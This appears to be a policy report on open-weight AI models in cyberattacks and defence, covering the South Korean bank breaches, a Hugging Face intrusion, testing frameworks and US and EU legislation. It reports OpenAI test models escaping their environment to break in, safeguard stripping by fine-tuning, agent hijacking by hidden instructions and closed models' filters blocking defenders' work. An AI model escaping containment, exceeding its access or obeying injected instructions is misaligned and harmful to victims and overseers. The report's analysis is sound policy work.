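South Korean officials were cautious at first about AI's role in the attacks. President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet there were "signs" of AI in some of them, and an unnamed official told the news agency AFP that the attacker had very probably used ARTEX, an open-source tool from China. The American security company CrowdStrike published the most detailed account on 7 October. The attacker had left directories open on the internet, and CrowdStrike's researchers found in them settings for ARTEX and records of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's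 AI coding tool.

In 2026, a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub as a tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX scans a target, works out possible routes of attack and sends requests to whichever language model its user has connected, which could be ChatGPT or Claude as well as DeepSeek. The GitHub page included a warning not to test it on live systems.

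The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* gives the clearest description of how the tool, the model and the person using them fitted together. The table separates the three because headlines about a "Chinese AI" attack could refer to any of them.

| Part of the operation | What investigators found | What they had not established |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Probably carried out the attacks, from a server that the attacker controlled | How many of the steps it took without human direction |
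| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Served as ARTEX's main language model | Whether another model would have done as well, or refused |
| GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Ran in separate Claude Code sessions | What either contributed to the break-ins |
| Claude Code | Held instructions for penetration testing, and questions about selling Korean data | Which model answered each question |
| The attacker | Ran the servers, supplied instructions in Chinese and looked for buyers | Identity, level of skill, and whether one person acted alone |

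The published accounts do not show whether a Claude model answered the attacker's questions about where to sell the stolen data. Most news reports say the attacker asked Claude, but the attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, which can work with other companies' models. The difference matters because a Claude model would have had Anthropic's safeguards, while GLM-5.3 has hardly any that work.

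DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did much of the language work in the operation, which supports the concern about open-weight models. But the attacker probably used it through a proxy or reseller rather than a private copy, so the company running the server could in principle have noticed the requests and blocked them. The case shows that a cheap, loosely supervised model is useful to a criminal. It is weaker evidence of the danger specific to open weights, which is that people can run them where nobody else can monitor their use. Open weights may still have helped indirectly, because many companies can sell access to the same model and some of them will not check what customers do with it.

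CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It based this on the use of ARTEX and the instructions in Chinese. Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, warned against concluding from a Chinese tool that China was behind the attacks, since anyone can download such tools and models. In one of the Claude Code sessions, the user asked for a security researcher's CV and supplied inconsistent personal details. According to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), the first date of birth would have made the applicant 19, but a later entry gave an age of 26. Police had by then traced 28 internet addresses, most of them used to hide the attacker's real location.

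Four days later, the South Korean security company Logpresso linked a Telegram account from CrowdStrike's report to a Chinese group that knocks websites offline for paying clients. Logpresso cautioned that the link did not establish who had broken into the banks, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*. The owner of a phone number connected to the account denied any involvement.

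President Lee said that AI now made hacking easy even for people without special skills. The attacks do not prove this, because nobody knows how skilled the attacker was. They are better evidence that AI makes hacking faster. Lim thought human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on so many institutions, but this was his judgement, and he had no comparable campaign to measure against.

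In response to the breaches, ARTEX's developer stopped updating and publicly distributing the tool, and said it would become closed-source. Copies that people had already downloaded kept working, just as downloaded model weights do when a company regrets publishing them.

### Why nobody can count the attacks

At least one other campaign combined an open-weight model with software from a closed-model company. The security company Deepwatch describes intrusions in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that analysts attributed with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. The attackers used DeepSeek V4-Pro to work out what to do next and Claude Code to carry out the commands.

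Attackers have used closed models for longer than open ones, and in more documented cases. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans* (2025) reports that the group Kimsuky got ChatGPT to produce photographs for a forged military identity card, although ChatGPT blocks direct requests for identity documents. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to fraudulently get remote jobs at large American technology companies. Three months later, it reported an attack allegedly carried out for a Chinese state-sponsored group. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* calls this the first attack orchestrated by AI.

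This list is longer partly because Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find, while nobody holds such records for a model on a private machine. CrowdStrike could describe the Korean operation in detail because the attacker left some directories open. A more careful criminal with a private copy of GLM-5.3 might leave no sign that AI was involved. Known cases therefore probably understate the misuse of open-weight models more than that of closed ones. They don't show how much is missing, and a lack of records is a poor reason to assume that hidden attacks are common.

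To estimate the marginal risk of open weights, researchers would need to know how many attacks would have been prevented if the attacker had been limited to closed models that refused to help. No such count exists. Even the attacker in South Korea, who used models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, also used Grok 4.6, which is closed. ARTEX can connect to ChatGPT or Claude, so the attacker had alternatives, though a supplier might have blocked the requests or closed the account partway through.

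Researchers could take the attacker's requests from CrowdStrike's session records, send them to several closed models with their ordinary safeguards switched on, and see which ones the models or their filters stopped. The test would cover only one campaign, and a real attacker would reword a request that failed. But it would measure what closed models refuse, which is otherwise guesswork, and security companies could repeat it whenever they recovered similar records.

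### Hugging Face and other defenders

The best-documented use of an open-weight model in defence is still Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in, for which staff used GLM-5.2 after closed models' filters interfered with the work. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had broken in after escaping from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026, in Portuguese) explains that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for an internal test of hacking skill.

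The attack came from closed models without their usual safeguards, and those safeguards then hindered the victim. OpenAI had done to its own models roughly what an outsider does when fine-tuning an open-weight model to stop refusing. Unlike with an open-weight model, OpenAI still held the only copies afterwards and could shut them down.

The models got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploads, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Hugging Face had also used a language model to detect the intrusion. Exame attributes GLM-5.2's advantage in the later analysis to control rather than performance. The closed models could presumably have analysed the records at least as well if their suppliers had allowed it.

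Verified access, approved in advance, could have solved the filter problem, so the case supports open weights less directly than it first appears. But that access would not have kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data on Hugging Face's own machines.

Other evidence suggests that defenders find these models good enough. Graphistry tested GLM-5.2 on investigating security incidents and told Axios that this was the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who wanted results close to those of the leading closed models. But, as with attacks, nobody has counted how often defenders rely on open-weight models or how often closed models have refused their requests.

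After the bank breaches, South Korean financial authorities were considering whether to ease rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks could use AI in their defences. Such rules restrict the connection a hosted model needs to its supplier. A bank could keep more of the separation by running an open-weight model inside its own network, but it would have to buy the hardware and vet the model itself.

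## Proposals to test or restrict releases

Officials could start by opening the White House's voluntary tests to open-weight models, as they reportedly considered doing within days of excluding them. A developer would lend the government an unreleased model for up to 30 days and could still publish it whatever the tests showed. This would delay a release by at most a month and take some staff time. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, a Reuters report, lists Nvidia and Meta among the companies whose staff discussed the rules with the White House on 4 August, so officials already had contacts at two American publishers of open weights. But the change would affect only developers who chose to take part, and testing a model as released would not show what it could do after other people modified it.

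### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai propose that developers attack their own models before publishing them. The tests would have to include hostile fine-tuning, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but Tse and colleagues also want testers to merge the model with others, delete parts of it and edit its weights directly. Auditors would therefore need full access to the weights. Tampering with a model gives a better idea of the most harm it could do than testing only its answers to prompts, which shows only the minimum.

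Developers would have to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, post-training, tools or manner of release. For example, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but changed the post-training, so test results for GLM-5.2 would have been badly out of date within two months.

Serious testing would be expensive. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least a million dollars for computing, and testers might have to spend about as much to match that attacker. This would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of a model that had already cost a company hundreds of millions, but few university laboratories could afford it. Tse and colleagues would therefore set the amount of testing by how capable the model is. Models that surpass the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, those at the same level would get standard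 tests, and those well below would get a simplified evaluation.

This saves small developers money, but it repeats a weakness of the Seoul commitments. A dangerous open-weight model could qualify for the light treatment once closed models were far enough ahead of it.

The result also depends on which attacker the testers assume. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has several levels, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biosecurity and computer security. Testers would fix the description before they began, so that they could not switch to a weaker attacker after seeing a worrying score.

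Testers might assume that the attacker is a lone criminal with $500, a rented machine and a free month. They might then try public jailbreaks and a short fine-tune, and check whether the model could break into a small company's network. If they instead assumed ten engineers with $2 million and a year, a full programme of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks would be justified. The same model could pass one test and fail the other, and anyone who knew which attacker the testers had assumed in each case could see why.

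Testers of open-weight models have good reason to assume that the attacker is a team of ten engineers, since such a team can wait for better training methods and may share its fine-tuned models with amateurs. A regulator or outside auditor would be better placed than the developer to decide which attacker to assume, because the developer has an incentive to choose a weak one.

Testing can be inconclusive even when the rules clearly describe what to test for. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Whoever sets the rules must decide what happens after such a result. Blocking release whenever doubt remains would stop some harmless models, but allowing it would let some dangerous ones through.

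### Releasing a model in stages or in parts

Tse and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages. A developer could first offer a model on its own servers, then admit vetted researchers and auditors, then let approved users download it, and finally publish the weights. They cite Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 as an example. A staged release takes the developer longer and delays people who need to run the model privately, but most other customers can use the hosted version in the meantime.

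The developer can reverse the early stages of a release but cannot recall weights that approved users have downloaded. If a hundred organisations receive the weights, a leak from any one of them makes the weights available to everybody. Requiring approval can still help for a short period, such as a few weeks in which security teams repair flaws, but it is an unreliable way to keep a dangerous model private for years.

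A developer might instead publish only part of a model. Tse and colleagues describe early work on training a model so that selected abilities are in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei called modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio a promising way to make open models safer. Hacking would be hard to separate this way, for the same reasons that it is hard to filter out of training data.

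### Compulsory tests for open and closed models

Amodei is the most prominent advocate of compulsory testing. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares leading AI models to aircraft, which an American regulator must approve as safe before airlines can use them. He proposes that models trained with more than a set amount of computing undergo tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency, or private organisations under government inspection, could run the tests. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

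Amodei wrote his July statement after reports that American officials were considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. He said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using models with dangerous abilities would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted the same testing requirement for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought the test results should be used to decide whether open models were more dangerous.

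The same requirement would be harder for open-weight models to meet. A tester can fairly judge a closed model with its filters and account checks in place, if they work, but has to judge an open one without them. Two models with equal hacking ability could therefore get different results. This would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also give developers a commercial reason to keep their models closed.

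Anthropic (2026) also published a detailed proposal in June. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic calculations of AI training) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

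These conditions exempt start-ups and universities, but also any small company that publishes a dangerous model. They would almost certainly also exempt someone who downloads a large model and fine-tunes it for hacking. The proposal is therefore narrower than Amodei's July call to test all sufficiently capable models. It does say that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on ability, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

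OpenAI called for compulsory national rules in September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted rules based on what models can do, with independent assessment and an evaluation before deployment. Such rules would suit models fine-tuned for hacking better than a computing threshold would, because the danger lies in what these models can do and the extra training may take little computing power. In August, five Democratic senators had asked for a law making tests permanent for the most advanced American-made models. Such a law would not cover Chinese models, although the senators' letter also complained that American developers faced "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese models looked easier to use.

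A compulsory test may still have little effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. A developer could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a law meant to cover them needs to keep them private until testing ends, and the government needs to fund enough testers to prevent long delays.

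On 30 November, Amodei set out five rules for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account, reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm under existing law. Liability could give open-weight developers a reason to consider misuse that the tests did not cover, but Tse and colleagues note that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone else modifies a model for harmful purposes.

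Amodei acknowledged in July that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thought limited cooperation might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Governments have less of a shared interest in preventing hacking, because many of them do it themselves.

### Limits above which the weights stay private

Tse and colleagues give the fullest account of when a developer should withhold weights. They take their limits from a general framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that the developer needs stronger safeguards. The red lines cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, among other dangers.

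A developer applies the lines to an open-weight model by considering four dimensions. Deployment environment means where and under what supervision people will use the model. Threat source means who or what could cause harm, including attackers, faulty systems and the model itself. Enabling capability means what the model can do after a well-resourced attacker has altered it. Societal resilience means how well people can withstand the harm and recover from it. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed society's resilience.

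The same reasoning supports a wider safety margin for open-weight models. Anyone can run an open-weight model without supervision, so its developer should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of skill than a closed model, where filters and account checks reduce the risk. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered to remove refusals or cause harm | Publishes the weights, documents the model and watches for reports of harm |
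| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with added protections by the developer and hosting sites | Releases in stages, restricts access, or offers a hosted version while evaluating the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates again |

Tse and colleagues do not quantify the extra margin and ask developers to judge the four dimensions together. Developers can therefore take account of improved defences, so a model that was too dangerous to publish in June could be safe to publish in December, after companies had repaired the flaws it could exploit. But published weights become available in every country at once. A large bank may have installed every update while a rural hospital has not, and the developer has to decide whose resilience to base its judgement on. The developer is also judging its own product, and a voluntary framework does not require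 it to choose the cautious answer.

Under Amodei's fifth rule, a government could instead set limits on models' abilities and block the training or use of any model that passed them without a matching improvement in safeguards. For an open-weight model, the safeguards would presumably have to survive fine-tuning. No current method reliably ensures this, so the rule might keep the weights of any model above the limits private. The developer could still sell access, but hospitals, banks and investigators could not run the model on their own machines. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a stricter bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, which would permanently outlaw AI systems too powerful for people to control, whether open or closed.

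### What existing law covers

The European Union already has binding rules for large open-weight models. Its AI Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model under a free and open licence, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Gomes explains that the Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if they publish the weights. They carry out the evaluations themselves and do not need government approval before release.

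The law places much lighter obligations on people who modify a model. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines treat a change to a model's abilities or risk as significant enough to make the modifier a provider if the modifier used more than one third of the computing used in the original training.

A $3,000 fine-tune falls far below that line. If a data-centre processor rents for $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $3,000 buys 1,200 hours, or about 1.7 × 10^21 operations. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the line is about 3.3 × 10^24, nearly 2,000 times as much, and reaching it would cost about $5.8 million. The table also applies the same hourly price to the 2.1 million processor-hours that OpenAI spent on gpt-oss-120b.

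| Spending | Example | Share of gpt-oss-120b's training | Share of a model trained with 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards, at the House committees' estimate of "a few thousand dollars" | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| $1 million | Minimum budget of OpenAI's imaginary attacker | 19% | 6% |
| $2.6 million | Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for its larger model | 50% | 15% |

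Only the Xiaomi-sized budget, spent on gpt-oss-120b, would exceed the one-third threshold. Different prices would change the shares, but a $3,000 fine-tune would stay far below the threshold at any plausible price. Even a million dollars spent on improving hacking skill would not reach it in either case. The Commission could still argue that a cheap change had greatly increased a model's risk, because the computing test is only a guide, but a result below the threshold would weaken that argument.

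California's SB 53 has a similar gap, since it places no duties on someone who spends $3,000 altering another company's model. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and does not exempt open weights. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but a company becomes a frontier developer only if it used that much computing itself, which would cost about $174 million on the assumptions above. Most duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

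Amodei classes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which mainly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. New York aligned its law closely with California's, so the RAISE Act probably has the same gap for people who modify models.

Lawmakers could close the gap by covering anyone who publishes a derived model above a set level of hacking capability, however little the training cost. A company that sold an unrestricted cyber fine-tune would then have to test it. Thousands of hobbyists might also have to test harmless models unless the rule included a cheap preliminary check. Criminals would ignore the rule, but it could give hosting sites a reason to remove the models criminals upload.

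### The case against restriction

Opponents of restriction point out that foreign developers will keep publishing. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*, an opinion column, argues that an American ban on using Chinese models would hurt new businesses that depend on cheap models and would not stop Chinese models from becoming popular elsewhere. This is a strong objection to a ban, and Amodei largely agrees with it. It also partly applies to American tests. CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, so delaying a weaker model from Nvidia would protect few people. Tests would be more useful if an American developer were about to publish the most capable open-weight model, or if China adopted similar tests.

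Gomes objects that closed models share the fine-tuning problem. That is a reason not to regulate open models alone, but it supports testing both kinds, including the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. Gomes's list of useful measures includes evaluating models for safety before release and testing them again after modification.

Gomes also warns that restrictions could drive people towards unsupervised suppliers. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples suggest that people evade rules when they badly want a technology, although neither involved restricted weights, which are files and so easier to smuggle than processors. Countries that cannot train their own models would have the most reason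 to turn to other suppliers, and Gomes reports that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the graphics processors that AI needs. A short test before release would give these countries much less reason to switch than a permanent ban would.

Restricting releases could also deprive defenders of tools. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j points to Hugging Face's use of an open model during its July break-in. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation adds that people can see, and therefore fix, flaws in open models. Tse and colleagues say this help for defenders contributes to society's resilience. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His example is biology, where an attacker might weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. Zhang cites early polling of experts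 that suggests AI may favour attackers in the short term, at least in hacking.

Neither side has settled the question for hacking, but the answer matters less for tests than for bans. A ban would prevent investigators like those at Hugging Face from using the next model like GLM-5.2, while a test would usually delay their access by a few weeks. The developer could give vetted defenders access in the meantime.

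The companies asking for rules would also gain from them. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks call this regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar complaint, though Meta publishes open-weight models and has its own stake in the outcome. Lower prices are a large part of what customers would lose under such rules. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut said it cut its coding costs by 90 per cent by moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

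Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but that this had never been his goal. How the tests work matters more than his motives. Exempting small developers and using independent testers would answer much of the complaint. But Anthropic's proposal would still cover the largest open-weight publishers, and a pass mark that gave too much credit for filters would favour closed models. The Cato Institute argues more broadly that policymakers should not favour one kind of model. A ban on open weights would openly favour closed models, and a badly designed test could also do so by accident.

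### What the new Congress may change

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that their victories and public concern about AI have made safety legislation more likely. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unenthusiastic about such legislation.

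Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill she began with Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. None of the reported changes specifically addresses open weights. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to go further and let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. To work for open-weight models, that power would have to include stopping the publication of their weights.

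More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus to help write AI bills and advise Congress quickly after incidents. The caucus could give some Republicans a way to support testing without endorsing the whole Democratic programme.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Amodei likewise wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Under either arrangement, California could extend SB 53 on its own to cover people who modify models.

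## Proposals to trace use, strengthen defences and fund alternatives

Laws on future releases cannot affect the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Officials, companies and think tanks have therefore also proposed measures that do not restrict releases. Some would reveal who uses an open-weight model or keep it out of sensitive systems. Others would speed up software repairs or help American developers publish more models. Many of these proposals respond to American companies' growing dependence on Chinese suppliers, but reducing that dependence may do nothing to stop an attacker who downloads the same models.

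### Finding out who uses which model

The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Airbnb, for example, would have to say that Alibaba's Qwen helps run its customer service. Officials hoped publicity would discourage companies from using Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), a 27 November briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, still describes it as under consideration.

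A company can only declare a model it knows about. Cursor's customers did not know they had anything to declare until Anysphere disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Government departments would need to check their own systems too. The Straits Times notes that an American government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

The House committees' November report recommends a standard for identifying where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models and other components in a product. Yeni Şafak reports that companies and government agencies would use the list to work out what they are running. For example, a small firm might fine-tune Qwen to read invoices and sell the result to a payroll company, whose software a hospital then buys. Qwen will appear on the hospital's list only if the small firm declared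 it. An auditor with the firm's weights could check by comparing them with Qwen's, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. The hospital can't make that comparison because it sees only the software's answers.

The standard would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The Manhattan Institute points out that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models, and that Qwen alone has 151,448 derived models on Hugging Face. That count presumably excludes models whose makers did not name Qwen as the base.

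Lawmakers could also impose duties on the sites that host models and the companies that run them for customers. Hosting sites could ask uploaders to name the original model and could remove copies advertised as lacking safeguards. Companies that sell access could check customers' identities and monitor for attacks. The table shows how much each measure could reveal.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can show about a private copy |
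|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Chinese models in a company's products and operations | Only what the company knows and reports |
| AI bill of materials | Models inside software that a customer buys | Nothing, if nobody sells the software |
| Checks on model files | Whether a file matches the original, and possibly which model it came from | Nothing, unless the owner hands over the file |
| Duties on sharing sites | Who uploaded or downloaded a file | The first download, but not later copies or use |
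| Duties on companies that sell access | The customer's identity, requests and answers | Nothing |
| Investigations of break-ins | Settings and records that an attacker left behind | Whatever the attacker failed to hide |

Duties on companies that sell access to AI models might have helped in the South Korean bank breaches, because the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a proxy or reseller. Such duties would also give careful criminals a reason to run models privately. Many of them would then have to rent processors, and a cloud company can check who its customers are without reading their data. But it would have trouble telling which customers to examine, because GLM-5.3 fits on about ten data-centre processors and plenty of ordinary businesses rent that many.

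Investigating break-ins afterwards looks more promising for learning how often attackers use open-weight models. The House report proposes that the cybersecurity agency CISA coordinate reports of AI-related incidents and that an independent board investigate serious ones. In November, House Republicans introduced a bill to create such a board inside CISA, with a Democrat as co-sponsor. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could establish causes and recommend changes but could not regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. That protection might make victims more willing to share their records. Nobody has yet counted how often attackers use these models, and the board could begin to do so if it published which models it found and how attackers got access to them.

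### Keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems

In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The November report's proposals would extend the ban to all Chinese AI models in federal systems and to work on federal contracts. They would also remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. MeriTalk describes an earlier bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would let agencies use such models only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office.

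In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. The government later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models could be harder to remove because people can adapt and rename them. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security problems to pay less up front.

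Some evidence suggests that buyers take a risk. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 test in which CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on leading American ones. In a hijacking, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. Neither result shows that the developer intended harm, and the Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a Chinese state backdoor in any of these models.

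Uren calls the House report's account of the risks "a bit handwavy". The report warns of problems that ordinary tests may not detect, but any AI system could have such problems. DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and Uren thinks companies should take such precautions wherever a model comes from. Yeni Şafak notes that the committees did not establish that the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, Anysphere or DoorDash had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

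A well-designed ban could still protect an agency from hijacked agents and badly written code. It would not have affected the person who broke into the South Korean banks, who had no federal contract. It could also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, and a federal contractor might not be allowed to do the same. An exception for security staff working on isolated machines would solve most of that problem.

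Sanctions over distillation would also target developers rather than attackers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, but officials had taken no punitive action by the time of the Reuters report on disclosure. A sanctioned developer could lose customers and suppliers, but its published weights would still work. Existing restrictions did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 while the company was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits exports to the companies it names.

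Treasury has also proposed banning covered American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. Holland & Knight explain that the rule would drop the present computing thresholds, because the department thinks no single measure can currently distinguish advanced models. A company that built a commercial agent on somebody else's model would count as a developer, while one that fine-tuned a model strictly for internal, non-commercial use would not. This definition would cover derived models that computing thresholds miss, but the rule would apply to a company's investors and wouldn't restrict what the company publishes.

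Limits on computing power could affect attackers more, by delaying the next model they can download. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators already doing so must in some cases get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot AI's operations, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already behind schedule a week after the rule took effect, and a source thought the rule could push its release into 2027.

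Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on computing power mainly affect the large first stage of training, while efforts to stop distillation affect post-training and could slow smaller updates sooner. Z.ai got GLM-5.3's gains in hacking entirely from post-training an existing base model. Limits on large training runs might therefore delay GLM-5.5 without stopping Z.ai, or anyone else with enough money, from training another model like GLM-5.3. Z.ai and DeepSeek have also been working with Huawei to train on Chinese processors.

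### Using the head start to repair software

Closed models reach a given level of hacking skill several months before open-weight ones, so defenders can use them to find software flaws first. If developers fix those flaws and users install the updates, attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit when an equally skilled open-weight model is released. This approach works regardless of who publishes the model, and it also protects against criminals who use closed models or no AI.

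OpenAI gives trusted defenders early access through a programme called Daybreak. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used the company's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the software's makers have published fixes for all four. ENISA and its sister body CERT-EU also reviewed 27 software projects with leading models, including OpenAI's. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95 per cent, or about 84. That is a low rate of false alarms, though it excludes potential flaws that nobody had assessed.

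Poland's national cyber incident response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, which CERT Polska confirmed would prevent attacks it had already observed, so at least some attackers had found flaws before the defenders did.

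These examples come from OpenAI itself, which has an obvious reason to concentrate on successes. OpenAI also reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, but that figure measures how much text the models processed and doesn't show how many systems became safer. Even so, the fixes are real, and Anthropic's partners found far more flaws through Project Glasswing.

A fix protects a machine only once it is installed. Suppose defenders take a month to find a flaw and the software's maker takes two more to repair it. With a capability lag of four to seven months, owners then have one to four months to install the fix. If they update half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, 50,000 out of 100,000 will still be vulnerable after one month and about 6,000 after four. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why installing patches faster can help as much as finding flaws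 earlier.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. GLM-5.3 had both versions when it built complete exploits on ExploitBench. Once a patch is public, an attacker using GLM-5.3 does not need the model to discover the flaw, only to exploit it on machines whose owners have not updated. The head start in finding flaws then no longer protects those owners, even if the best closed models remain well ahead.

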